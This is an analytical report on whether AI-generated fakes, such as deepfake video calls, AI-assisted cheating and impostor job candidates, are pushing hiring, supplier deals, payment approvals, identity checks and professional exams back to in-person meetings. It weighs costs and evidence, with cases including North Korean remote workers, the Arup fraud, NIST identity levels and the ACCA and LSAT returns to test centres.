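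Gartner also projects that one in four candidate profiles will be fake by 2028, and SHRM, the American human-resources association, and many others have repeated the forecast. Dynamic Business says the category includes anything from a résumé edited with AI to a full video deepfake. An employer that assumed 25% of candidates were impostors would badly overestimate the value of interviewing in person, because most people who polish a résumé with AI are who they say they are.

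### False remote workers

The best-documented impostors work for North Korea. In May 2022 the US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI warned that the country had sent thousands of skilled IT workers abroad, who took remote jobs under false identities to fund its weapons programmes. In July 2025 a federal court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in over $17 million. Companies posted laptops to her home, where she kept them running so the workers appeared to be in the United States.

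The scheme brought in roughly $55,000 per company, but an employer's loss could be smaller or much larger. A company that receives usable software has lost little money, though it may have broken sanctions. A worker who steals source code can do far more damage. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some North Korean workers were holding stolen data to ransom, and advised employers to do as much of their hiring and onboarding as possible in person.

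The advice makes sense because someone in China using a stolen American identity can't easily turn up at an office in Dallas. Requiring a visit works even if nobody at the office is good at spotting fakes.

Interviewing in person works less well if the impostor has local help. A Maryland man who pleaded guilty in 2025 had got jobs at 13 or more American companies, which paid him over $970,000 while people overseas did the work. One company interviewed him by video and checked his driving licence and passport. Both were genuine, so he would have passed the same check in person.

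### What a single visit protects

To stop a real candidate from reading out AI answers, an employer has to watch them work without AI. This is easier in person than on a video call, although people can smuggle cheating aids into a room too. The table shows what different kinds of presence are likely to achieve.

| Problem | One visit before the offer | Passport check on the first day | Regular work in the office |
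|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplies a real candidate's answers by video | Helps if the visit includes an unaided test | No help | Poor work shows up, but slowly |
| A stand-in takes the interviews, then the candidate starts work | Helps if staff compare the visitor with the person who starts | Helps if staff kept a picture of the interviewee | Helps if an interviewer works nearby |
| A worker abroad uses a stolen identity | Usually stops it | Usually stops it | Stops it |
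| A local accomplice gets the job and passes the work on | No help | No help | Usually stops it |

A stand-in could attend the visit as well as the video interviews, but the employer could detect this by keeping a photograph to compare with whoever starts work, which costs almost nothing. Handing over the laptop in person instead of posting it would also hinder someone who keeps a room full of laptops for workers abroad, but not an accomplice who is willing to collect it.

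The timing of the in-person interview also matters, because candidates can use AI to cheat on the earlier remote tests that decide who gets invited. Suppose 100 people take an online test. Eighty take it honestly, and 20 of them pass. The other 20 cheat with AI, and 18 of them pass. If the employer invites 10 of the 38 who passed at random, nearly five of those invited will be cheats on average.

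If the visit exposes every cheat, the employer won't hire one. But it pays $600 each for ten trips and gets only about five honest finalists, or about $1,140 per honest finalist. The honest candidates who passed also had only a 26% chance of an invitation, compared with 40% if there were no AI and the would-be cheats had passed at the same rate as everyone else. Because the visit comes in the last round, it doesn't help the people who lost their places earlier.

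Without such a check, cheating can take months to discover. Namrata Kamdar, a co-founder of the testing company Testlify, told SHRM Labs about a customer whose new employee had passed the firm's earlier tests but couldn't do the work. The firm spent about a month onboarding the person and another two months coaching them before letting them go.

### Letting candidates use AI

Some employers avoid the problem by permitting AI, mostly for written applications. In ISE's 2025 survey, 46% of employers did not object to candidates using it at some stages. Of 79 employers that described what they allowed, 61% permitted AI for CVs and cover letters and 41% for application questions, but no more than 8% permitted it in any one of online assessments, assessment centres or interviews. ISE also found that 82% of employers gave candidates guidance on AI in 2026, up from 55% the year before.

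In June 2025, the design-software company Canva announced that it expected engineering candidates to use AI tools in technical interviews, and it replaced its screening test in computer science fundamentals with AI-assisted coding. Google, by contrast, wanted to check fundamentals in person. Both policies can make sense, because Canva was testing how well candidates work with the tools its engineers already use, while Google was testing what candidates know without them. Employers' demand for AI skills has grown since then. By June 2026, 75% of American technology job openings required AI fluency, according to figures from the jobs site Dice, quoted by Dynamic Business.

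An employer that allows AI in interviews no longer needs to meet candidates in person to check whether they used it. This lowers the premium on presence, though the employer may still want to confirm the candidate's identity. The test also has to be hard enough that scores depend on the candidates' own judgement. If a model can solve the whole task from one prompt, everyone gets full marks and the employer can't tell the candidates apart.

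Kamdar recommends tests based on the actual job, with follow-up questions that ask candidates to explain their reasoning. In Testlify's platform data, some people do well on a test but badly when questioned about their own answers, or finish a 25-minute exercise in under ten minutes. She thinks such tests are better than more monitoring, which can penalize honest applicants. However, Testlify sells tests, and SHRM Labs had chosen the company for its accelerator programme. Candidates on a video call can also use hidden software to generate their explanations. Follow-up questions should therefore work better in person, or in an interview where AI is allowed and the questions are too hard to answer well with a model's first response.

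### Interviews with a machine

While some employers bring finalists back to the office, others now leave the first interview to AI. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) links the growth of AI interviews to the surge in applications, which reached 141 per graduate job in Britain this year. In a Greenhouse survey reported by Dynamic Business, 63% of American job seekers had been through an AI-led interview in the past year. British employers that recruit students seemed more cautious in 2025, when only 3% of those using recorded video interviews left them entirely to AI.

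In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human recruiter, an AI voice interviewer, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start work, and were 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days.

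This is good evidence that an AI interviewer can screen candidates for this kind of job at least as well as a human. But the experiment didn't compare video interviews with in-person ones. Thirty days is also a short time to discover that someone can't do the work, as Testlify's customer did.

Applicants seem divided about AI interviewers. When Jabarian and Henkel offered a choice, 78% chose the AI. But in the Greenhouse survey, 38% of job seekers had left a hiring process because of an AI interview, and Cawley (2026), in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*, reports that people who already have jobs avoid these employers. Disclosure may explain part of the difference. People who choose an AI interviewer know they will be talking to a machine, while the most common complaint to Greenhouse was that nobody had told them. People without a job may also be less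 willing to leave a hiring process. Some candidates have started to send their own avatars to interviews.

In Greenhouse's late-2026 survey of recruiters, about two-fifths said that AI interviews had helped them find strong candidates they might have missed, according to Employment Practices Solutions. More than half had also added human interviews, not necessarily in person, and these slowed hiring.

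AI interviewers could also lower the share of interviews held in person, even if the number held in person rises. Suppose a company used to hold 100 telephone interviews and 10 in-person interviews for a job. It now has an AI interview 1,000 applicants and invites 12 finalists to interview in person. In-person interviews have increased by a fifth, but their share of all interviews has fallen from 9% to just over 1%.

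### Who doesn't come

Employers that require in-person interviews can lose good candidates as well as spend money on fares. In *Getting to Work* (2014), the economist David Phillips gave public-transport subsidies to randomly chosen clients of an employment agency in Washington, DC. In the first two weeks, they applied and interviewed for 19% more jobs than clients who received no subsidy. The effect was largest for people who lived far from available jobs. If local bus and train fares can deter people from applying, having to pay for their own flight should deter many more.

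Marinescu and Rathelot (2018), in *Mismatch Unemployment and the Geography of Job Search*, found that job seekers on an American website were 35% less likely to apply for a job ten miles away than for one in their own ZIP code. The daily commute probably deterred them more than the interview did. So most applicants for an office job already live nearby, and requiring an in-person interview excludes few of them.

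Requiring in-person interviews for a remote job could exclude many candidates. Suppose a firm has five finalists who look equally good on paper, and a difference of one standard deviation in ability is worth $10,000 to it. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above. If two of the five refuse to travel, and are no better or worse than the others, the firm loses about $3,200 in expected ability. That is more than the $1,800 it would spend to bring in the other three.

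The loss would be smaller if the two who refused were impostors or had little interest in the job, and larger if they were the strongest candidates, who may already have jobs and be unable to take a day off. Even if the employer paid their fares, they would still need the time off.

Shibu cites a 2023 American Staffing Association poll in which 70% of more than 2,000 American adults preferred an in-person interview to a telephone or video call. But the poll measured preference, not willingness to pay for a flight. A commentator told SHRM that opinion would probably be more evenly split in big cities, where more employers offer remote work. He thought that candidates for office jobs want to see the workplace and meet their colleagues before they commit, and that this may matter less for fully remote jobs.

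Requiring an in-person interview excludes the fewest candidates when the job is in an office, where the employer will soon meet the new recruit anyway. Employers hiring for remote jobs face a greater risk from impostors, but they would also lose more good candidates by requiring a visit. They could reduce travel costs by interviewing everyone by video, then inviting only their chosen candidate to a passport check and a short test without AI. With five finalists, they would usually pay for one trip instead of five.

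## Are deals and payment approvals moving back to in-person meetings?

Companies also pay people to travel to buy goods, win customers and check on businesses they have invested in. Economists studied these trips well before generative AI, when the main worry was that a distant partner might be unreliable rather than fake.

### Why importers visit suppliers they already know

*The value of face-to-face* (Startz, 2021) uses a survey of 620 traders in Lagos, Nigeria, who had imported clothes, electronics and other consumer goods in 2013 or 2014. Although 88% used smartphones and the traders usually dealt with foreign suppliers by phone call and text message, 61% had travelled for business at least once in those two years.

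An importer who orders from Lagos has a search problem, because it is hard to find out which shoes are on sale in Guangzhou this month. The importer also has a contract problem, because the supplier might keep the advance payment without sending the shoes. An importer who flies to China can see the latest styles and pay for them on the spot.

Startz estimated the size of both problems with a model of how traders choose between travelling and ordering. On average, ordering remotely meant getting goods 1.7 months behind the newest available and paying 15.5% more for them.

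The extra payment makes honesty profitable for the supplier. In a simplified version of the model, a batch of shoes costs $100 to make, and an honest supplier has a 90% chance of getting another order after each one, so it gets ten orders on average. At a price of $111, an honest supplier makes $11 per order, or about $111 in total, which is as much as it would get by taking one payment and sending nothing. At any lower price, it would make more by cheating. An importer who pays on the spot doesn't need to offer more than $100.

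When traders ordered from China without going there, the average shipment contained $18,240 of goods. If the 15.5% surcharge applied, it made up about $2,450 of that. The average trip to China cost $2,238, not counting the trader's time. The two sums are close, so it makes sense that some traders travelled and others stayed home.

Traders in Lagos were about as likely to visit a supplier they had used for years as a new one. This counts against the idea, suggested by some laboratory experiments on trust, that one early meeting can make years of remote contact work. Styles kept changing, and each advance payment gave the supplier a new chance to cheat.

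These estimates depend on the model being right about why people travel. Traders who travelled paid 32% less per unit, but Startz does not treat this as the effect of travelling, because those who travel may differ from those who don't. When the same trader bought from the same country both with and without travelling, the gap was only about 14%. Wiles and Houeix (2024), in *Relational Frictions Along the Supply Chain*, suggest that smartphones and social media could ease both problems for small importers, though most of the Lagos traders already had smartphones and still travelled.

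### Exports and start-ups

Cristea (2011), in *Buyer-Seller Relationships in International Trade*, studied sellers instead of buyers, using airline tickets and export records for 17 regions of the United States from 1998 to 2003. Regions that exported 1% more to a given country bought about 0.24% more business-class travel to it. The link was strongest for goods that involve a lot of research or are hard to cover fully in a contract. Comparing regions that sold to the same country in the same year rules out some other explanations, such as a country attracting more exports because it is rich and more travelers because it is pleasant to visit.

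Cristea's theory is that exporters travel to build relationships, which make buyers value their products more. But the data can't distinguish these trips from trips to negotiate, customize a product or fix it after the sale, and Cristea warns that the results show correlation, not causation. Still, the estimate suggests that trade can grow much faster than travel. If it held for large changes, doubling exports would be associated with only 18% more business-class trips, so trips per dollar of exports would fall by about 40%.

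Poole (2013) found that business travel between the United States and another country was followed by new American export relationships there, mainly where people did not speak English. If the travel helped partly by making communication easier, live AI translation could now provide some of that benefit by video, which would lower the premium on presence.

*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, uses new airline routes to get closer to cause and effect. Venture capitalists invest in young companies and then advise and monitor them. Between 1977 and 2006, new routes cut the round trip for 1,131 pairs of investors and companies by an average of about two hours. Bernstein and colleagues compared how these companies changed after the new routes opened with how companies without a new route changed, allowing for local booms at both ends of the journey.

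After a new route opened, companies produced 3.1% more patents, and other inventors cited each patent 5.8% more often. The chance that a company would go public or be sold for a substantial sum in a given year rose by up to 1.4 percentage points. The results were similar for routes that opened because airlines had merged or started a new hub, events that no single start-up could have caused. The effect came mostly from lead investors, who do most of the monitoring.

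Bernstein and colleagues could not observe the visits, but 83% of the 306 venture capitalists they surveyed agreed that a direct flight would make them visit a company more often. The experiment therefore shows the effect of an easier journey rather than of one extra visit, which could be larger or smaller. It also concerns companies the investor had already chosen, so it is good evidence for monitoring in person but not for vetting strangers that way. The data end in 2006, when video calls were much worse, so the advantage of visiting in person over the best remote alternative may have shrunk since.

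### What went wrong at Arup

In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong paid out about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* identified the employer as Arup, a British engineering firm.

The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, gives the police account without naming the firm. An employee received an e-mail from someone posing as the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting them to a group video call about confidential transactions. Police believe the fraudster had made the video in advance from public online clips and recordings of the chief financial officer. The people on screen could not respond to anything the employee said. After giving instructions on the call, the fraudster made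 an excuse to end it and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

The employee made 15 transfers to five accounts within a week, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. The fraudsters also used WhatsApp, e-mail and one-to-one video calls to seem more credible.

Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that the fraudsters had not broken into any of the firm's systems. He called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering", meaning that they deceived people into making payments they thought were genuine. Out of curiosity, Greig tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software. It took him about 45 minutes, and the result wasn't very convincing.

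Arup's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025) says the deception involved fake signatures as well as fake voices and images. It also says the firm began a thorough review of its governance and processes, but it does not identify which payment control failed. Arup (2024) put the total cost, including associated costs, at £25.4 million, about £5 million more than the stolen money was worth.

The employee discovered the fraud by contacting headquarters, according to Stewarts' *Multi-million pound deepfake fraud reveals the danger posed to businesses*. The check therefore took almost no effort, but the employee made it only after the fifteenth payment.

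Such cases were still rare at the time. Hong Kong police began counting deepfake frauds separately in 2023 and had recorded three by the end of May 2024. In the third, a trading company employee agreed to pay nearly HK$4 million after a video call of almost half an hour with a fake finance chief. Police believe this video was also a recording. The legislator who asked the question had cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in a year. Both figures could be right, since most attempts may never be reported to the police.

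### Cheaper ways to approve a payment

Calling a finance chief's usual number to confirm a large transfer works nearly as well as having them fly to Hong Kong to approve it. If one request in 10,000 is fake and the payment is $1.7 million, about the average transfer in the Arup case, the expected loss without any check is $170 per request. If a call to a stored number catches 95% of fakes, it saves about $161. A meeting after that call could save at most the remaining $8.50, far less than the trip would cost.

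Even a perfect deepfake would not raise the premium on physical presence much for payment approvals, because staff can verify a request by calling the real finance chief on a known phone number.

The call has to be compulsory, though. A fraudster who says a deal is secret gives the employee a reason not to ring anyone, and an employee who has just seen the boss on screen may not think a call is necessary. The phone number must also come from the company's own records, because a number in the fraudster's email will reach the fraudster.

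A second approver helps if they check the request separately. If each approver would miss half of all fakes and they judge independently, only a quarter will get past both. If they watch the same fake video and reassure each other, they could still miss half. This was a risk at Arup, where other employees had also been told to attend the meeting, according to police quoted in The Standard. Two approvers also protect against a dishonest finance chief, which neither a phone call nor a meeting can do.

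A limit on payments to new accounts caps losses even when everyone believes the fake. If Arup had required a call to headquarters before staff sent more than $1 million in total to new accounts, it would have lost at most $1 million before that call. The limit has to apply to the total, because a $2 million limit on each payment would have let the average transfer through. A delay of a day or two before the first payment would also have given the employee time to mention the deal to a colleague in Britain, and would have done little harm unless the deal was urgent.

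Police in Hong Kong take the same approach. They advise people to ask callers to move their heads, test them on the content of the conversation, confirm requests for money by phone, and avoid video calls from unknown callers. They don't advise people to meet in person. The head-turning test has become less reliable, but it would have exposed a recording that couldn't respond. Companies can also require the finance chief to sign approvals cryptographically, so staff don't have to judge whether a face or voice is real.

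### A first deal with a stranger

A buyer dealing with a new supplier has no phone number on file to call. The number on the supplier's website may belong to a fraudster who made the company up. Even if the company is real, a phone call does not show whether its products are good or whether it will ship them.

| Check | Request from a colleague | First deal with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Uses a number the company already has | Needs a number from an independent source, such as a customer the buyer knows |
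| Second approver | Can ask the colleague separately | May have only the stranger's own documents to go on |
| Limit on payments | Caps the loss until someone checks | A small first order caps the loss, but a patient cheat may deliver it |
| Visit | Adds little after a phone call | Lets the buyer inspect the goods and pay on the spot |

Fakes also weaken the Lagos traders' method of keeping suppliers honest. Paying $111 for a $100 batch of shoes works because a supplier who cheats loses future orders. Someone who can use AI to create a new company every week, with staff photographs and a convincing salesman on video, has no future orders to lose and will take the $111.

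Suppose 5% of new suppliers are fakes of this kind and the rest are honest at that price. A buyer who orders remotely then spends an average of $111 ÷ 0.95, or about $117, for each batch that arrives. A buyer who visits pays $100 on the spot, so the saving from a visit has risen from $11 to $17 per batch. On an order of 200 batches, the saving rises from $2,200 to $3,400, which might persuade a trader who used to stay at home to fly to China. With a supplier who has delivered for years, the saving is still $11 per batch, because the buyer already knows that the supplier exists.

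The buyer might not need to go in person. An inspector who lives near the factory could visit for much less than the price of a flight, but the buyer would have to trust the inspector. Startz argues that agents and financial services generally move the contract problem to someone else, and are useful only if that person can solve it more cheaply. When Startz added to the model an escrow service like Alibaba's at the time, which holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, few traders wanted it at realistic prices. A higher risk of fake suppliers would make escrow more attractive, so some of the new demand for safety might go to escrow instead of travel.

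For small deals with strangers, even a short visit can cost more than the fraud it prevents. In the first deepfake case that Hong Kong police solved, a gang used face-swapping software and stolen identities to apply for online loans. The sums involved came to HK$200,000 (roughly $26,000) over about 11 months. If lenders made 10,000 borrowers come to a branch, at a cost of $20 each in fares and time, the visits would cost $200,000 in total. They would be worthwhile only if they stopped about eight such gangs.

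### Has business travel changed?

The Global Business Travel Association expects only 1.3% more business trips in 2026, which suggests that deepfakes aren't causing many business people to start travelling again. At last year's cost per trip, the extra trips would account for less than a fifth of the expected growth in spending.

Even the extra trips may have little to do with AI. The association did not expect inflation-adjusted spending to have recovered fully from the pandemic by 2025, so companies may still be returning to old habits. On the other hand, AI could be preventing a fall in travel. A company that buys better video equipment may cut travel to internal meetings but send more people to inspect new suppliers, so its total number of trips might not change.

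Budgets make the figures even harder to interpret. Arup has more reason than most companies to distrust video calls, but Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting* reports that Arup cut staff by 5% in the year to March 2025. Those job cuts could have reduced its travel that year even if the remaining staff had become more cautious about video calls.

The purpose of each trip would be better evidence. Deepfakes should increase first visits to new suppliers, borrowers and investment targets more than visits to existing clients. Cheaper fares or a recovery from the pandemic should increase both. If a company's first visits rose by 8% and its repeat visits by 3%, the five-point difference would be a rough estimate of the effect of distrust. That estimate would be too high if the company had been looking for new suppliers for another reason, such as tariffs.

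Changes in written rules would be easier to interpret than travel totals. If an insurer stopped covering advance payments to suppliers that nobody had visited, citing deepfakes, the link to AI would be clear. A venture capital fund's rule that a partner must visit a company before investing would be weaker evidence unless the rule was new, because investors already had reasons to visit before AI.

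Opinion surveys have the same problem. Cristea cites one in which 95% of 2,300 *Harvard Business Review* subscribers said face-to-face meetings were key to building long-term relationships, 89% to negotiating contracts and 79% to meeting new clients. These answers date from more than a decade before ChatGPT, so similar percentages today would not show that AI had changed anyone's mind. A rise in the figure for new clients alone would be more informative, since new clients are the people a company is least able to check by other means.

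The events industry, which profits from live meetings, promotes them as the last trusted space. A better economic argument for conferences is that they spread the cost of travel over many contacts. A buyer who spends $2,000 to attend a trade fair and meets 20 possible suppliers pays $100 per supplier, far less than visiting each factory would cost. But a fraudster can buy a ticket and print business cards, so the buyer would still need to check that the person at the stand works for the company on the badge.

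## Are identity checks and examinations moving back to physical sites?

Several examining bodies have gone back to test centres. Identity checks have changed less, because most rules still let people prove who they are from home. Public agencies and examining bodies publish their rules on who must attend in person, and these rules show a return to physical checks more clearly than travel figures do.

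### How an identity check works

Identity proofing establishes for the first time that a person is who they claim to be. A bank does this when someone opens an account. When the customer logs in later, the bank needs only authentication, which confirms that they are the person who enrolled.

Identity proofing has three main steps. The organization collects evidence, such as a passport. It then checks that the passport is genuine and that its details match official records. Finally, it confirms that the passport belongs to the applicant, usually by comparing the applicant's face with the photograph.

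Fraudsters can use synthetic media to attack the second and third steps of a remote check. An image generator can produce a picture of a passport that never existed, and face-swap software can give a fraudster the face on a stolen one. Checking official records exposes an invented person but not a thief who uses a real person's details. A fraudster can also bypass the camera with an injection attack, in which software feeds a prepared video to the website as if it came from the applicant's webcam. This is much harder in an office, where the organization owns the camera.

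### What the American standard requires

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the main US standard, SP 800-63-4. NIST finalized the volume on identity proofing, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), in July 2025. The volume defines three levels of assurance and grades evidence of identity as fair, strong or superior. A student card can count as fair, and a passport with a chip as superior. The table summarizes the rules in NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*.

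| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Remote or on site | Remote or on site | On site only |
| Minimum evidence | One fair piece | One superior piece, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Same as level 2 |
| Ways to tie evidence to the person | Include a code sent to a known address, a tiny bank payment or a face comparison | Include a face comparison, a posted code or a digital ID | Comparison of a face or other biometric, such as a fingerprint |
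| Member of staff | Optional | Optional | Required, in the room or by video |

Levels 2 and 3 require the same documents. At level 3, the applicant also has to travel to a site the organization controls, and the organization has to keep a biometric sample. If staff are in the room, they must check the applicant for putty or glue.

Even level 3 doesn't require face-to-face contact. The applicant can use a kiosk with built-in scanners while an employee watches by high-resolution video. NIST allowed this in earlier versions too, under another name. Only the applicant has to travel, so one employee could serve kiosks in several towns. The kiosk protects against injected video because the applicant can't choose the camera or the software. For this purpose, much of the benefit of physical presence seems to come from controlling the equipment.

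At level 2, the requirements are slightly lighter for applicants who see a member of staff on site. They have to prove ownership of only their strongest document, while remote applicants have to prove ownership of every document. The standard also requires controls against injected and altered media in remote video sessions.

NIST still accepts a code sent by post at level 2, and says it gives "reasonable deterrence against scaled, high-volume attacks". A fraudster who can generate 10,000 faces in an afternoon can't easily collect letters from 10,000 homes. Relatives can intercept the letter, and thieves can have post forwarded, so NIST advises organizations that face a high risk of this to use other methods. Still, a letter costs about as much as a stamp, and the applicant doesn't have to go anywhere.

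The European Union allows remote identity checks for qualified electronic signatures, which have the same legal force as handwritten ones. Under a 2024 amendment, a provider can identify a new customer in person, through a digital identity wallet, or by another method if an accredited assessor confirms that it identifies people with a high level of confidence. However, an assessor's approval may become outdated as fakes improve.

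Notaries have mostly moved away from requiring physical presence. Virginia began letting notaries work by video in 2012, and most American states now allow it. Banks haven't clearly tightened their rules either. In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit warned them about deepfake identity documents and suggested precautions including multi-factor authentication and live audio or video checks.

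### Social Security and the cost of a visit

The US Social Security Administration pays pensions and disability benefits to more than 71 million people. In March 2025 it proposed requiring people who applied for benefits by telephone to also prove their identity online. Fortune (2025) reported that those who couldn't would have to visit an office, which could bring in thousands of extra people every week while the number of offices was shrinking.

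On 26 March, the Social Security Administration relaxed its new identity requirements by exempting applications for disability insurance, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income, which supports people with very low incomes (*Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements*, 2025). It later relaxed the rules again, but people still could not change their bank details by telephone alone. They had to get a one-time code through an online identity check or go to an office.

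The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that opposed the restrictions, estimated their effect in *Nearly 2 Million More People Will Need to Visit Social Security Offices*. When the agency planned similar limits on address changes, benefit letters and tax forms, CBPP raised its estimate to 5.3 million extra trips a year, which would increase visits by 17% from the previous year. The estimate excludes trips caused by the suspension of an automatic process through which 2.9 million immigrants and new citizens had obtained Social Security numbers in a year.

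These are forecasts of visits, and the second may be too high. FedScoop's *SSA push to expand online ID verification for phone services sparks backlash* describes a less strict plan, in which the agency would encourage callers to use the online check for routine services. If callers can refuse, fewer will need to travel. AARP, which represents older Americans, objected even to this version because it expected the online check to worsen customer service.

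CBPP expected the restrictions to add nearly 3 million hours of travel a year. That is an average of about 34 minutes for each of 5.3 million trips, but some trips would be much longer. CBPP's *Restricting Phone Services for Social Security Will Harm Seniors* found that 6 million older people faced a round trip of more than 45 miles, measured in a straight line. In 31 states, more than a quarter of older people would need over an hour to get to an office and back, according to *ICYMI* (2025), a summary of CBPP's work from Senator Warren's office. The estimates in CBPP's *Social Security Service Restrictions Burden Seniors With Long, Unnecessary Travel* assume that people drive and meet no traffic, so a disabled person who depends on buses could take much longer.

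The online alternative makes the burden more unequal. People with a smartphone, a credit history and some confidence with computers can stay at home. Biometric Update's *Social Security Administration's digital wall will deny access to beneficiaries* notes that older, disabled and low-income people have the most trouble with online identity checks, especially those based on credit records. Many of them also find travelling hardest, so the visits the rule causes are likely to be harder to make than the average beneficiary's visit.

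Some people will give up rather than travel. SOC's *Doing Less With Less* (2025), a report from a coalition of labour unions, cites several studies that found fewer people apply for and receive benefits when in-person service is harder to get. It also reports that eight states have more than 5,000 beneficiaries per field-office worker. People who do travel may still struggle to be seen, since appointments are compulsory and scarce, according to CBPP's *Abruptly Eliminating Social Security Phone Services Threatens Access to Benefits*.

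An agency can require too many visits because it doesn't pay for the travel. Suppose a false request to change bank details costs the agency $2,000, and a visit catches 80 percentage points more of these requests than a telephone call. If staff time costs $8 per visit, the agency saves money when more than 0.5% of requests are false. But if each visit also costs the beneficiary $40 in fares and time, visits are worthwhile overall only when the rate is above 3%. Between these two rates, requiring visits saves the agency money but costs beneficiaries more than the agency saves.

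A code sent by post might stop many of the same frauds more cheaply. The agency already has most beneficiaries' addresses, so it could send the code there and change the bank details only after the beneficiary entered it. People who needed the change urgently could still visit.

By December 2025, the agency was planning to halve visits to its offices, according to internal documents that Biometric Update describes. If 5.3 million more trips would have been a 17% increase, the offices were receiving about 31 million visits a year, and halving that would leave fewer than 16 million. The agency had required some people to come in person while trying to reduce total visits. Because its stated aim was to prevent fraud in general, the case is better evidence of the burden of physical checks than of AI's effect on demand for them.

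### Exams return to test centres

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 530,000 students worldwide, stopped selling most remote sittings of its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams to test centres from March 2026. In its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, ACCA says it has become concerned about security "as technology evolves". Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said cheating systems were outpacing the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. One student said a friend had photographed exam questions and given them to a chatbot.

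ACCA still offers remote exams in countries where it has no test centre. It has centres in more than 90 countries, and members and students in 180. To stop people exploiting the exception, it cancels the result of anyone who sits a remote exam in a country other than the one they chose when booking. Its sustainability diploma remains available remotely everywhere, perhaps because cheating on it does less harm than cheating on the main accountancy qualification.

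The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) made a larger change to the law school admission test (LSAT), which most applicants to American law schools take. Since August 2023, test takers had been able to choose between a test centre and their own home, according to WTOP's *The LSAT Moves to In-Person Only* (2026). In February 2026, LSAC announced that almost everyone would have to go to a centre from that August. The decision followed a scandal over businesses in mainland China that sold help with cheating on the remote test, according to ABA Journal.

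AI seems to have been less important here than for ACCA. FindLaw quotes a testing-security executive who said cheating rings film questions with hidden cameras and sometimes take over a candidate's computer to answer for them. A human expert can supply the answers, so this doesn't require AI. A test centre makes the takeover harder because the candidate doesn't control the computer.

Susan Krinsky, an LSAC executive, gave some evidence for the decision in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*. She said that about 40% of candidates took the test remotely, but they accounted for most of the scores that LSAC held back for checks. A remote candidate was therefore at least 1.5 times as likely as one in a centre to have a score held. This doesn't show how many cheated, because a held score only indicates suspicion and remote tests may raise more false alarms.

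These decisions changed the share of exams taken in person by very different amounts. ACCA says the vast majority of its students already used test centres, so its share could rise only a little. About 60% of LSAT candidates already tested in person, and in *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026), LSAC expected the figure to rise to nearly 100%. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* reports that 26,559 people took the August 2025 test, 39% of them remotely. If the same people took it under the new rule, around 10,400 more would have to travel, minus those with exceptions. LSAC aimed to have over 32,000 places, about 20% more than it would need.

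Not every test has moved back to physical sites. The GRE and GMAT, which people take to apply for graduate study, have kept their at-home versions, according to *Is Remote Testing Ending?*, a blog post by the company GradPilot. The tests' owners have updated security instead.

### Did fewer people pass or turn up?

Some ACCA students told PQ Magazine that they would be watching whether pass rates fell in March 2026 (*Remote exams U-turn*). Across four papers with figures for both March 2025 and March 2026 (taxation, financial reporting, performance management and financial management), the average pass rate rose from 49% (OpenTuition, *ACCA pass rates*, 2025) to 49.5% (ACCA, 2026).

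This doesn't mean there was little remote cheating. If 10% of students had sat their exams remotely and one in ten of those had passed only by cheating, stopping them would lower the overall pass rate by one percentage point. Pass rates in individual papers changed by more than that, with taxation down two points and performance management up three. The number of students who completed their final exams fell by 14%, from 3,877 to 3,334, but this could also be because fewer students had reached their last paper.

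The new rule did not reduce entries overall. The March session had 1.7% more entrants than a year earlier, and the June session had 7.2% more, rising from 111,639 (ACCA, 2025) to 119,662 (ACCA, 2026). Some people may still have stayed away without it showing in totals this large. Students told PQ Magazine that Northern Ireland had one centre and that Devon and Cornwall had none, and one student described a round trip of 280 miles.

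The two bodies treat distance and disability differently. Krinsky, in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, says LSAT candidates can ask to test remotely if they live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre. Someone 170 miles away on a fast road could face a 340-mile round trip. Candidates can test at home if they have an approved medical need that a centre can't meet. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) says ACCA also makes medical exceptions, but ACCA's guidance offers disabled students extra support inside its centres.

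Honest students may still prefer the new rule. If employers stop believing remote results, a qualification earned at home without cheating loses value. A student with that qualification might gladly pay $100 to travel to an exam that employers trust, like the honest partners in the die game who would have paid to meet. The rule harms students who can't travel at all, and they don't get this benefit.

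### What a physical check can miss

Someone who turns up at an office can still hand over a forged document. Staff can feel the paper and scan the security features, which makes it riskier to present a crude forgery in person than to upload a picture of one from home. But these checks wouldn't have caught the Maryland man who took remote jobs for people overseas, because his passport and driving licence were genuine. A person may also use their real identity while acting under threat, so NIST requires organizations to train staff to look for signs of coercion, both on site and by video.

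Stand-ins can go to test centres too. A hired expert needs either an identity document with the candidate's name and the expert's face, or a strong resemblance to the candidate. As with job interviews, a photograph helps detect them. If the examining body sent a photograph of the test-taker with each score, a law school could compare it with the student who arrives in September, even if the forged document was perfect.

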